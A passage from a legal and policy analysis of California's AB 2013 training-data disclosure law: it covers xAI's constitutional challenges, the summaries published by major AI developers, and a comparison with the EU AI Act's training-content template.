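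The opinions suggest a rule that reconciles the two cases. A state can require a company to tell buyers what its product is, but the state has to pay if it publishes enough for a competitor to copy the product. On an ordinary reading of "high-level", AB 2013 requires only the first kind of disclosure. An order to name the supplier of case notes is harder to classify, because the name alone doesn't explain how to make the product but may be the only information a competitor lacks.

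The economic impact of that order depends on how a court defines the property. The secret of the supplier's name would lose all its value, but the developer's whole collection of data might lose very little. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court refused to treat the space above the station as separate property, so California would probably ask the court to consider the whole collection. The developer would rely on *Monsanto*, where the Court treated a trade secret as property in its own right.

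### Is publication an automatic taking?

xAI would prefer to avoid this weighing altogether. Its complaint argues that AB 2013 is a taking *per se*, meaning automatically, because it appropriates the company's right to exclude others from its information, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make this argument more plausible than it was in 1984. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a federal programme that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. The Court held that this was an automatic taking, and that personal property has the same protection against physical appropriation as land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours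 a day on 120 days a year, even though the farmers lost only part of their right to exclude people.

A company that has to publish a trade secret loses all right to exclude others from it. Judge Selya compared trade secrets to land in *Reilly*. He observed that ten acres in Manhattan are worth more than ten acres in rural Maine because more people will pay to get in, and he thought secrets get their value the same way.

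xAI faces a difficulty because publishing a secret on a website involves no physical entry or removal of property, and because the Court used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*. *Cedar Point* also lets governments attach some conditions to permits and licences, such as pesticide registration.

The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) is a more immediate obstacle. The drug manufacturers' association, PhRMA, argued there that Oregon would automatically take trade secrets whenever it published them, because publication would destroy all their value. The court gave three reasons for rejecting this:

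- the Supreme Court had not treated the disclosures in *Monsanto* as automatic takings;
- the rule about total loss of value comes from a case about land, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), and may not apply to other property;
- not every disclosure would destroy all of a secret's value.

The last two reasons don't fully answer xAI's argument. PhRMA relied on the total loss of value and didn't claim a physical taking. xAI relies on the right to exclude, which mattered in *Cedar Point* even though the farms kept most of their value. The first reason does apply to xAI, and the panel hearing its appeal would need a good explanation for departing from it.

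### Drug makers and the right to sell

The court in *Stolfi* then had to apply the *Penn Central* factors. Oregon's agency could publish a manufacturer's trade secrets if the public interest required it, though it had never done so. The court held that drug makers had no reasonable expectation of secrecy because they had chosen to sell in a "highly regulated" market. They could stop selling in Oregon if they valued their secrets more than their sales there. PhRMA's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* quotes the court as finding the arrangement "materially indistinguishable" from the one in *Monsanto*.

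PhRMA objects that selling a lawful product isn't a benefit granted by the state. Judge Torruella made a similar point in *Reilly*, where he thought permission to sell cigarettes was nothing like a pesticide registration. PhRMA also relies on *Horne*, in which the government suggested that growers who disliked the raisin programme could sell their grapes for juice or wine. The Supreme Court replied that the government may not hold access to a market "hostage", and limited *Monsanto* to benefits such as a permit to sell hazardous chemicals.

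This is a serious objection. Drugs resemble pesticides because a manufacturer needs federal approval to sell either. But Oregon doesn't grant that approval, so it is odd for Oregon to demand something in return for it. The petition's question for the justices is whether companies in highly regulated industries can have a reasonable expectation of secrecy. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) describes the possible consequences for other regulated sectors.

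It also isn't clear how far *Stolfi* reaches. PhRMA presents the ruling as a categorical bar on takings claims by regulated industries. "Part of the Appeal" offers a narrower reading, that the claim failed because PhRMA challenged the law on its face and therefore had to show that *every* disclosure would be a taking. The court could not say that on any of the three factors.

xAI brings its property claim as applied to itself, so it doesn't have to prove nearly as much. It can also say that Oregon protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure, while AB 2013 doesn't protect them at all.

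### Were AI developers on notice in 2022?

Because AB 2013 reaches back to January 2022, it matters how heavily AI was regulated then. Developers could release a model without a licence or approval of its training data. They were subject to privacy, copyright and consumer protection laws, as most businesses are. If those laws made AI "highly regulated", almost every industry would be, and few companies could expect to keep trade secrets.

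Congress had considered going further. According to Musser, a 2020 bill would have required detailed records about models used to make decisions about individuals, and a 2021 bill would have removed trade secret privilege for algorithms in criminal cases. A developer might have expected some regulation after these proposals, but it would have had more trouble predicting a duty to tell the public where its data came from.

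Other courts consider more than whether an industry is highly regulated. PhRMA explains that the Federal Circuit, which hears many takings claims against the national government, also considers whether the owner knew about the problem behind the regulation when it acquired the property, and whether it could reasonably have anticipated such a rule. A developer in 2022 knew that people worried about biased data. In 2016, ProPublica had published an influential investigation of a program for predicting reoffending. But a developer could have known about that problem without expecting to have to publish a supplier's name.

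California's better argument comes from *Corn Products* and applies in any industry. Anyone who sells a product should expect that a state may one day require fair information about it. That supports requiring a general description of training data, even for old models, but only weakly supports demanding a name that most buyers would have no use for.

### The same secret in three models

Suppose the developer has bought case notes from the same supplier since 2021 and uses them in models released in 2022, 2025 and 2027. Under *Monsanto*, whether forced disclosure would be a taking depends on the model.

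**The 2022 model.** The governor signed AB 2013 more than two years after the developer released this model. The closest precedent is *Monsanto*'s ruling on data from before 1972, but Monsanto worked in an industry with a long history of regulation and had already given those data to an agency. Neither is true of the developer. The Institute for Law & AI notes that applying the law to earlier models could strengthen a takings claim. California might answer that the developer had until January 2026 to withdraw the model, but the statute is unclear on whether withdrawal would end the duty to disclose.

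This is the developer's best claim on expectations, but it may be the worst on economic impact, because secrets about data lose value with age unless the developer still buys from the same supplier.

**The 2025 model.** By 2025 the law had been enacted, and the developer knew that a summary would soon be due. Its position resembles Monsanto's after 1978, when the company submitted data under terms it had been able to read. The developer could reply that it had found the supplier in 2021. The Institute for Law & AI would apply the law in force when a company developed the information, but in *Monsanto* the Court looked at the date on which the company submitted its data. AB 2013 involves no submission to an agency, so the nearest equivalent is probably the model's release, when a developer decides to do business on California's terms.

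The developer has a better reply about what those terms were. The law said only "high-level" and California gave no guidance, so the developer could reasonably have thought that "licensed medical data" was enough. If California later insisted on the name, it would be hard to say that the developer had accepted that condition in 2025.

**The 2027 model.** By 2027 the developer will have had years of notice, and perhaps guidance or court decisions explaining what a summary must include. If access to California's customers counts as a benefit the state can attach conditions to, *Monsanto* defeats the takings claim. *Stolfi* supports that conclusion if judges consider AI highly regulated by then, but *Horne* and *Reilly* weigh against it.

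The developer could also cite *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that a landowner can sometimes challenge a restriction that was already in force when he acquired the land. Otherwise, the Court said, a state could "put an expiration date on the Takings Clause". But the 2027 claim would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit.

xAI has models on both sides of the September 2024 signing. It released the first Grok ten months before it, and Grok 4 in 2025. A court could therefore accept the property claim for early versions and reject it for later ones, even if xAI used the same source for all of them.

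### An order to stop, or a payment?

Even a developer that proves a taking may not be able to stop publication. The Fifth Amendment forbids only takings without compensation, and the government can pay afterwards. In *Monsanto*, the trial judge blocked the pesticide rules, but the US Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because the company could sue the federal government for compensation.

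*Reilly* seems to be an exception, since the tobacco companies got an injunction. Musser takes the case as a warning to legislators that a court may strike down a disclosure law that provides no way to claim compensation. But Judge Torruella wrote in a footnote that injunctions are normally unavailable in takings cases and that this one stood only because Massachusetts hadn't objected to it on appeal. California would probably object.

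*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) made takings cases easier to bring and injunctions harder to get. A Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners to open any cemetery on their property to the public during the day. The Supreme Court held that one of the landowners, Rose Mary Knick, could sue in federal court without first seeking payment in state court, which an older rule had required. It also said that federal courts should not block a government's action if the owner can obtain compensation for it.

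A state is harder to sue for money than a township, because states are generally immune from such claims in federal court. xAI avoided this problem by suing the Attorney General for a court order instead of payment. To get money, it would probably have to sue in California's own courts for inverse condemnation, the claim owners bring to seek payment when a government has taken their property without formally buying it.

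Nobody seems to have tested a takings claim for a trade secret that California forced a company to publish. In 1982, when Oakland tried to acquire the Raiders football team, the California Supreme Court accepted that a government can condemn intangible property. If that includes trade secrets, an injunction on xAI's takings claim should be unavailable because xAI could seek compensation instead. California would strengthen xAI's case for an injunction by arguing that its courts could never award compensation for a lost secret.

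A declaration might be easier to get. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit allowed PhRMA to seek a ruling that publication without payment would be unconstitutional, because such a ruling would bind Oregon in later suits for compensation. A developer could also leave the supplier's name out of its summary and raise the taking as a defence if the Attorney General sued. The growers in *Horne* did something similar when they kept their raisins. The government demanded nearly $700,000, and the Supreme Court held that they didn't have to pay. A developer that tried this and lost could face civil penalties.

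The property claim is therefore less useful to xAI than the speech claim, which could block the law. A successful property claim might leave AB 2013 in force and send the company to state court to prove what its secret was worth. The measure of compensation in *Monsanto* was the secret's loss in market value. If the secret is the name of the supplier of case notes, that loss would depend on what a competitor could do with the name. If the developer had an exclusive contract with the supplier, the competitor couldn't buy the notes anyway, so California might owe very little.

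## Is the duty clear enough, and what have developers published?

The developer with the case notes would have no takings claim if "licensed medical data" were an acceptable answer. AB 2013 doesn't settle whether it is, and California has issued no guidance. xAI's vagueness claim starts from this uncertainty, because a company can't comply with the law without knowing what it must disclose.

### What the vagueness doctrine requires

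In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it forbids, and must give officials standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Arbitrary enforcement is a plausible worry here because the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can all sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and they might disagree about how much detail is enough.

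How clear a law has to be depends on what it regulates. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a village ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study a regulation in advance or ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and less in laws that threaten free speech.

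AB 2013 is a civil business regulation that compels speech, so each side can cite a vagueness standard that favors it. But judges worry about vague speech laws mainly because cautious people will say less than they are entitled to. A vague duty to disclose would likely push a cautious company to say more than it has to, which for xAI could mean revealing a trade secret. In practice, however, developers have responded to the uncertainty by publishing very little.

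### xAI's complaints and the court's answers

According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, Judge Bernal conceded that the phrase "high-level summary" is not "the picture of clarity standing alone", but he thought the list of topics after it made the duty clear enough. This answers only half of the complaint, because the list tells a developer which topics to cover but, for most of them, not how much to write.

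The history of the phrase helps California more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the bill's amendments. Industry groups had complained about technical feasibility, unclear definitions and weak protection for trade secrets, and a committee responded by replacing "a description" with "a high-level summary". The Senate later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. So xAI is objecting to words legislators added partly to protect companies like it. The change also suggests legislators wanted less detail than the original bill would have required.

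The statute defines neither "dataset" nor "data point." The judge replied that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint and hadn't alleged that the terms were ambiguous by industry standards. That is a good answer for "dataset" but a weaker one for "data point," which could mean a token, a web page, an image or a labelled example. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens of web text and the average page contains 1,000 tokens, it has 15 trillion data points counted as tokens or 15 billion counted as pages. Both counts are honest, but a reader who compared one company's tokens with another's pages would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

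The law lists twelve topics but says that disclosure is "not limited to" them, and xAI argued that it has "no way of knowing" what else it must publish. The judge cited Ninth Circuit authority that criteria aren't vague just because a law fails to list factors. He reasoned that if a law with no list can be clear enough, a law with an incomplete list probably is too. The comparison is a little strained, because factors guide an official's decision, whereas this list sets out what a company must write, and a company can't know to cover a topic the law doesn't name. A court could avoid the problem by holding that the state can't penalise a developer for omitting something outside the twelve topics.

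**Training and development.** AB 2013 requires documentation about data used to "train" a system, but the summary must describe datasets used in its "development". The statute's broad definition of training narrows the difference, but it still matters for data that shapes a model indirectly. For example, the ratings that Hugging Face used to train its page filter helped to develop later models, but those models were not trained on the ratings directly. Judge Bernal declined to decide what the two words mean until he had evidence of the legislature's intent and the industry's usage.

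He left the rest of the vagueness claim open too, because evidence requiring a different result "may arise." At trial, xAI could call engineers to testify that "data point" has no settled meaning. California would probably point out that xAI's competitors were able to write summaries.

### What the summaries contain

Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of compliance with AB 2013. The closest substitutes are the review by Shen and colleagues, the law firm Goodwin's comparison of two summaries in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and commentator Tyler Johnston's critique of Anthropic's summary, *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* The developers' summaries are also short enough to compare directly. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five brief paragraphs long. The headings on Meta's page match the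 law's twelve topics, though the page doesn't mention the law.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All its public systems | Claude models in general | All "AI at Meta" features and the models behind them |
| Named sources | None | None | Public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's use of its AI features |
| Size | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" | "trillions of tokens" |
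| Personal information | May include some | May include some, "incidentally" | May include names and other details people share |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes, with general purposes |

Users learn most from Meta's disclosure because it reveals that Meta trains on their public posts. Meta also gives some reasons for using synthetic data, such as adding labels and filling gaps in its real data. It doesn't really answer the copyright question, writing that the status of its data depends on "the nature of the specific data" and on how the law applies. Meta gives no date of first use, saying that there is "no single date" for all its datasets. But the statute requires "dates", so Meta could have given several.

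OpenAI is more forthcoming about dates. It says it started collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021. The second date is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but it may refer only to the systems that AB 2013 covers. OpenAI also tells readers that they can opt out of having their content used for training. The summary doesn't name the third parties that license data to OpenAI, although the company has publicly announced deals to use articles from the Associated Press and Axel Springer.

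Anthropic's summary is the most detailed of the three. In it, the company explains that it collects public web pages with its own crawler and uses privacy tools to obscure sensitive data. Johnston still argues that the summary falls short of the statute in several places. He thinks its figure of "billions of tokens" is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. The phrase is literally true, because 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but it would mislead most readers. Anthropic also refers readers to its model documentation for the period of collection. Johnston checked the document for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model, and didn't find the period there. He also found no dates of first use in that document or the summary.

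Johnston's most serious complaint is about books. In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world", and it bought and scanned printed copies as part of that effort. According to Johnston, Anthropic's California summary mentions neither the scanning nor the pirated collections that authors exposed in a lawsuit, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Downloading a pirated book doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a released model on it, so the pirated collections may not belong in the summary, but leaving out the scanned books is harder to justify. In a separate notice about model training, Anthropic does list "physical texts" among the material it may get from third parties.

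Johnston also ran an informal test. He gave Claude the text of the statute and asked it to write a vague summary for a hypothetical developer that followed standard industry practice. Some results closely resembled Anthropic's summary and included near-identical phrases. An AI detector had already classified the real summary as machine-written, which wouldn't matter if the summary were informative. The better objection is that Claude produced something so similar without any information about Anthropic's datasets.

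Google's statement covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, according to Shen and colleagues. It is the most direct about personal information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all write that their data "may" include it, but Google writes that some of its datasets do include "aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". The statute requires developers to say whether their data include personal information, and Google comes closer to doing so, although "and/or" leaves some doubt about which kind of information it means.

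xAI's California disclosure also lists only broad groups, including public internet data and material from third parties, as Popular AI reports. The company was more specific in Europe, where the law prescribes a form for each model. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the company ticked boxes for more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also disclosed that it trains on people's conversations with Grok, subject to their privacy settings, and that it generates synthetic data with its own models. It still named no outside dataset. But xAI told the California court that the amount of its data is a trade secret, and it will struggle to claim that for a range it has published itself.

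### One summary for many models

A single company-wide page might satisfy the duty to document each new release if it is accurate for every product, but it makes comparing products nearly impossible. A customer choosing between two OpenAI models will find the same description for both. A user of a Google image generator can't tell whether the personal information was used to train that product or a different one.

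General pages also rarely need updating. If a developer writes that it uses public, licensed, user and synthetic data, that will probably remain true of its next ten models, even if the mixture changes a lot. The developer can then argue that the old page already documents each new release.

Judge Bernal's hypothetical consumer, who asks about medical training data, would learn little from OpenAI's and Meta's summaries. OpenAI writes that its systems help to advance medical research, but neither company discloses whether it trained on medical data.

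### How the summaries compare with an independent standard

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment by academic researchers, gives some idea of what a fuller disclosure would contain. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific thing a developer could disclose. Twenty indicators concern data. Twelve of these cover how a company acquired the data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties, such as size and the mix of languages.

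Many of these indicators are much more specific than AB 2013's topics. For licensed data, for example, a company earns the point by disclosing its five largest sources by volume. Similar indicators cover public datasets, user data, new data created by people, and synthetic data. OpenAI's California summary names no source in any of the categories, so it would earn few of these points.

The average score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and assessed a partly different set of companies. But some developers had also stopped disclosing information they used to share. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. No company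 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

IBM scored 95, so a developer can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses generally scored higher, probably because their customers demand this information and can switch suppliers. IBM's example is therefore weaker evidence of what xAI could publish without hurting its business. The index came out a month before the first California summaries were due, so it can't show whether AB 2013 has improved disclosure, but it gives future researchers a baseline.

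### Enforcement so far

The Attorney General doesn't appear to have brought a case under AB 2013. At the end of November 2026, Popular AI still described enforcement against developers only as a possibility.

The state may be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to rule. A weak summary would also make an awkward first case, because the Attorney General would have to argue that "may include personal information" doesn't answer the question, and the developer would probably raise a vagueness defence. Anthropic's missing dates would make an easier case, because a judge can check whether a date is there without deciding what "high-level" means. The Unfair Competition Law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, but it isn't clear how a court would count violations on a single web page. If it counted one for each model, the penalty would be trivial for these companies.

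A false summary would be harder to catch. Outsiders can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether a developer bought a dataset or asked for anyone's consent, so Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from consumers, suppliers or the people who labelled the data. The Attorney General can subpoena a company's records, but first needs some reason to suspect the company.

### Loose and strict readings

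Supporters of California's law defend it by reading its requirement loosely. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), both lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, write in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that developers need only describe their datasets "in general terms", and they compare the result to an ingredient label. Unlike such a label, though, the published summaries mostly name categories rather than specific ingredients.

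The loose reading greatly helps the state against the property claim. Sokhansanj points out that if the Attorney General accepts summaries like OpenAI's, xAI would have to show that its own summary would reveal more. The loose reading also weakens the vagueness claim, since a company that can comply by writing a few general paragraphs has little to fear from the law's ambiguities.

But this reading weakens California's defense against the speech claim, because xAI can cite the published summaries as evidence that the law does little to inform consumers. If California responds that it expects more detail in future, that stricter reading would make the summaries more useful but would also revive the trade secret claim.

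Developers have been vaguer than they need to be to protect their trade secrets. Disclosing suppliers' names and the proportions of a data mixture does conflict with secrecy, but most of what these summaries omit conflicts with it much less. A rival gains nothing from learning that OpenAI's data *does* include personal information, rather than that it *may*, and would gain little from a separate entry for each model, a unit for the dataset's size, or the month in which collection ended.

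The Attorney General could therefore ask for better summaries without asking developers to reveal secrets. In informal guidance, he could tell developers to answer the "whether" questions with a yes or no, to say which models each answer covers, and to describe suppliers by category if they prefer not to name them. This guidance would also remove much of the uncertainty behind xAI's vagueness claim. But the state has so far avoided telling xAI whether the company's summary is good enough, and it could hardly issue the guidance without doing so.

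## How does the European Union reconcile disclosure with trade secrets?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. That phrase is no clearer than California's "high-level summary", which leaves developers to work out how much detail to give. But the EU also requires developers to follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duty covers free and open-source models too.

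Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, sets out the compromise with trade secrets. It calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and that takes account of the need to protect secrets. The summary is meant to help people with "legitimate interests", such as copyright holders, enforce their rights under EU law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) adds other likely users, including people whose personal data a developer scraped, researchers, and companies that need to know whether a model's data are diverse enough for their product. A European summary could be useful to these groups even if ordinary customers never read it, so xAI's argument that consumers would rather test a chatbot is weaker there.

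### What the template requires

| Part | What the developer must publish | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data, such as text or video | Exact totals and the proportions of the mixture |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, with links | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | The licensors, the works and the terms |
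| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that aren't public |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the collection period and the most-scraped domains | Individual pages and the remaining domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' data, and from which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and information about any others | The prompts and checking methods |
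| Other data | A description of, for example, scanned books and human ratings | The names of contractors |
| Processing | How it respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content | How it selects data to make the model more capable |

The Commission deliberately requires the most detail about datasets that anyone can download and the least about licensed data, because the rightsholders who signed the licences already know about them. This template would protect the developer that buys case notes from a little-known supplier. If the supplier licenses the notes on the doctors' behalf, the developer ticks "yes" for licensed data and "text" for its type. If the supplier is only a data broker, the developer describes the notes in general terms.

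The Commission's reason for this works for copyright holders but not for the other people it wants to help. A researcher studying medical errors, for example, isn't a party to the licence and would learn nothing about the notes.

The size ranges also reveal little. For text, they are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. The think tank Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office weakened the proposal.

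A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type that the developer used. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would have to name only the datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. The template formally covers every stage of training, but post-training datasets are usually far too small to reach this threshold.

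The most intrusive requirement is that a developer must list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, measured by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. Pages obtained through Common Crawl, a free web archive, count as part of a public dataset, so a developer that relied only on the archive could name it and list no websites.

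MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that this requirement has caused confusion. The Commission's wording is partly the cause. Its notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", which sounds like a paragraph, but the template calls for actual domain names and suggests a downloadable file. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) again describes "a list of the top 10%" of scraped domains, so the stricter reading, which requires actual domain names, is probably right.

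### The confidential documentation

Much of what the public summary leaves out goes in a second document. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets out the minimum contents. On data, these include where the data came from, how many data points there are, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. The developer must also describe any methods it used to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases.

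The documentation required by Article 53 of the AI Act can show a regulator the filtering methods that competitors would most like to copy. Anyone who receives it must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, which cover trade secrets. Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of information about it, but the developer can withhold trade secrets from them.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either document unless the model poses "systemic risks", the Act's term for dangers from the most advanced models. A small open-source developer must therefore still publish a summary but doesn't have to prepare a technical file for the regulator.

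### Why European law leaves more room for disclosure

A European court would mostly ask whether the disclosure is proportionate, whereas an American court applies separate tests to speech and property. The European court would not first have to decide whether a training data summary is commercial speech. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, the freedom to conduct a business, and property. Under Article 52, a law may limit these rights if it respects their essence, serves a general interest or protects other people's rights, and goes no further than necessary.

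The Charter also gives people a right to receive information, which supports disclosure. The European Commission relies on this right when it says summaries could help researchers. It also cites the right to intellectual property, but on behalf of the artists and publishers whose work the models were trained on.

The closest precedent is probably *ABNA* (2005), a case about animal feed. After the mad cow crisis, an EU directive required manufacturers to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, with a tolerance of 15 per cent either way, and to give customers the exact figures on request. Manufacturers objected that this would give away their formulas. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the labelling requirement but struck down the duty to give exact figures, because that duty threatened the manufacturers' investment in research and went beyond what public health required.

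By that reasoning, the template's broad ranges look safe. The list of domains is more vulnerable because a competitor could use it to find good sources. But the competitor couldn't learn from the names alone how to filter the data. A newspaper also can't easily enforce its rights if it doesn't know who scraped its site.

A company cannot defeat a disclosure duty just by calling something a secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check and wanted to know how the check worked. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' rights.

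The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 gives developers little help. It defines a trade secret much as American law does, but it leaves in place laws that, in the public interest, require companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. Its preamble adds that it creates no exclusive right to secret information, which makes a European trade secret look less like property than Monsanto's did. A developer could still claim compensation under the Charter, but it would first have to show that the disclosure deprived it of its property rather than merely regulating its use.

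The Commission's legal defence of the template is incomplete. The notice explains that developers need to give only broad ranges, but the footnote to this explanation in the text approved in July 2025 reads "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach" and cites no case.

No company appears to have challenged Article 53(1)(d) in court. Case C-250/25, a copyright case that the Commission described as pending in 2026, concerns text and data mining and press publishers' rights, not the duty to publish a summary. The two-month period for challenging the Act directly has ended, so a challenge would most likely come from a company contesting a fine.

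### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. The office can now fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 need a summary by 2 August 2027. If a developer can't recover old information without disproportionate effort, it may leave gaps as long as it explains them. California's law, which covers systems released since 2022, has no such provision.

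The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended other parts of the AI Act, doesn't seem to have changed any of this. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks the Omnibus's amendments in the text as of 27 July 2026, shows none.

Most large developers did not publish summaries of their training data until enforcement was close. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found four summaries and a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, got 93 per cent for transparency, and Microsoft's document got 33 per cent. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it "follows all relevant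 laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

OpenAI dated its summaries for two existing models 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the deadline. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries found by 7 August. None listed the websites the developer had crawled. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which version. The archive publishes dated snapshots, so an outsider who knew the date could check what the snapshot contained.

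The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 training data summaries, and another 46 models appear to need one. Small open projects get the best grades. Grok 4.5 gets a C for both transparency and usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

These grades measure how well a company filled in the template, not how much it revealed. Bria, an image company that trains only on licensed data, got high marks partly because the template requires so little about such data. The lab also chose its own weights and treats optional fields as mandatory. A missing summary doesn't necessarily mean that a company is secretive, since four of the models without one are IBM's, and IBM came first in the American transparency index.

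The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said these went to developers that hadn't published the training data form or hadn't answered earlier informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine for that alone. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that the requests come before any formal investigation. No fine over a training data summary appears to have followed.

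The AI Office will check summaries against the template, but it won't investigate whether a developer used a particular book or song. It has also opened channels for complainants and whistleblowers, who may be better able than the Office to spot a false answer.

### OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published summaries under both laws, and comparing them gives some idea of what the template adds. The European one is the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

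| | California | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All its public systems | GPT-6 Astra and later releases of it |
| Text | "trillions of tokens" | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Named datasets | None | Common Crawl |
| Websites crawled | None named | Types of site only |
| Licensors | None named | None named |
| Collection period | From about 2018 | Crawled from about March 2013 to May 2026 |
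| User data | People can opt out | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes, from GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models |

The European summary is more useful, mainly because OpenAI had to answer separate questions about one model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also discloses in it that experienced professionals created examples of office work to train the model, from which a business customer can infer something about what OpenAI wanted it to be good at.

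OpenAI still avoided some of the questions. On licensing, the template offers only "yes" and "no". OpenAI added a third box marked "other", ticked it, and wrote that its partnerships "may include" access to material that isn't public. It described kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, instead of listing domains. That might pass as a "narrative" summary, but it isn't the list that the European Commission described to Parliament.

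The March 2013 start date for web crawling is harder to explain, because OpenAI wasn't founded until December 2015. The company may have counted older material that someone else collected, but ready-made archives such as Common Crawl belong in a different section of the template. The date also doesn't match the 2018 start date in the Californian summary. The two documents might define collection differently, but readers can't tell whether they do.

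## What do food labels and securities disclosure show about laws of this kind?

Supporters of AB 2013 compare it to disclosure laws that most people already accept. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls the summary "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label" and mentions similar duties for drugs, cars and financial services. The comparison helps California in court, where judges rarely question such duties, but familiarity doesn't make a law useful or even lawful. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a case about minerals from central Africa, a dissenting judge pointed to what securities law already makes companies disclose. Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the majority, replied by quoting Charles Dickens on the laziness of arguing that "whatever is is right".

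The older laws are more helpful as evidence because they have been in force long enough for researchers to measure some of their effects, and because legislators had to decide in each case how to treat companies' secrets.

### How food labels treat secrets

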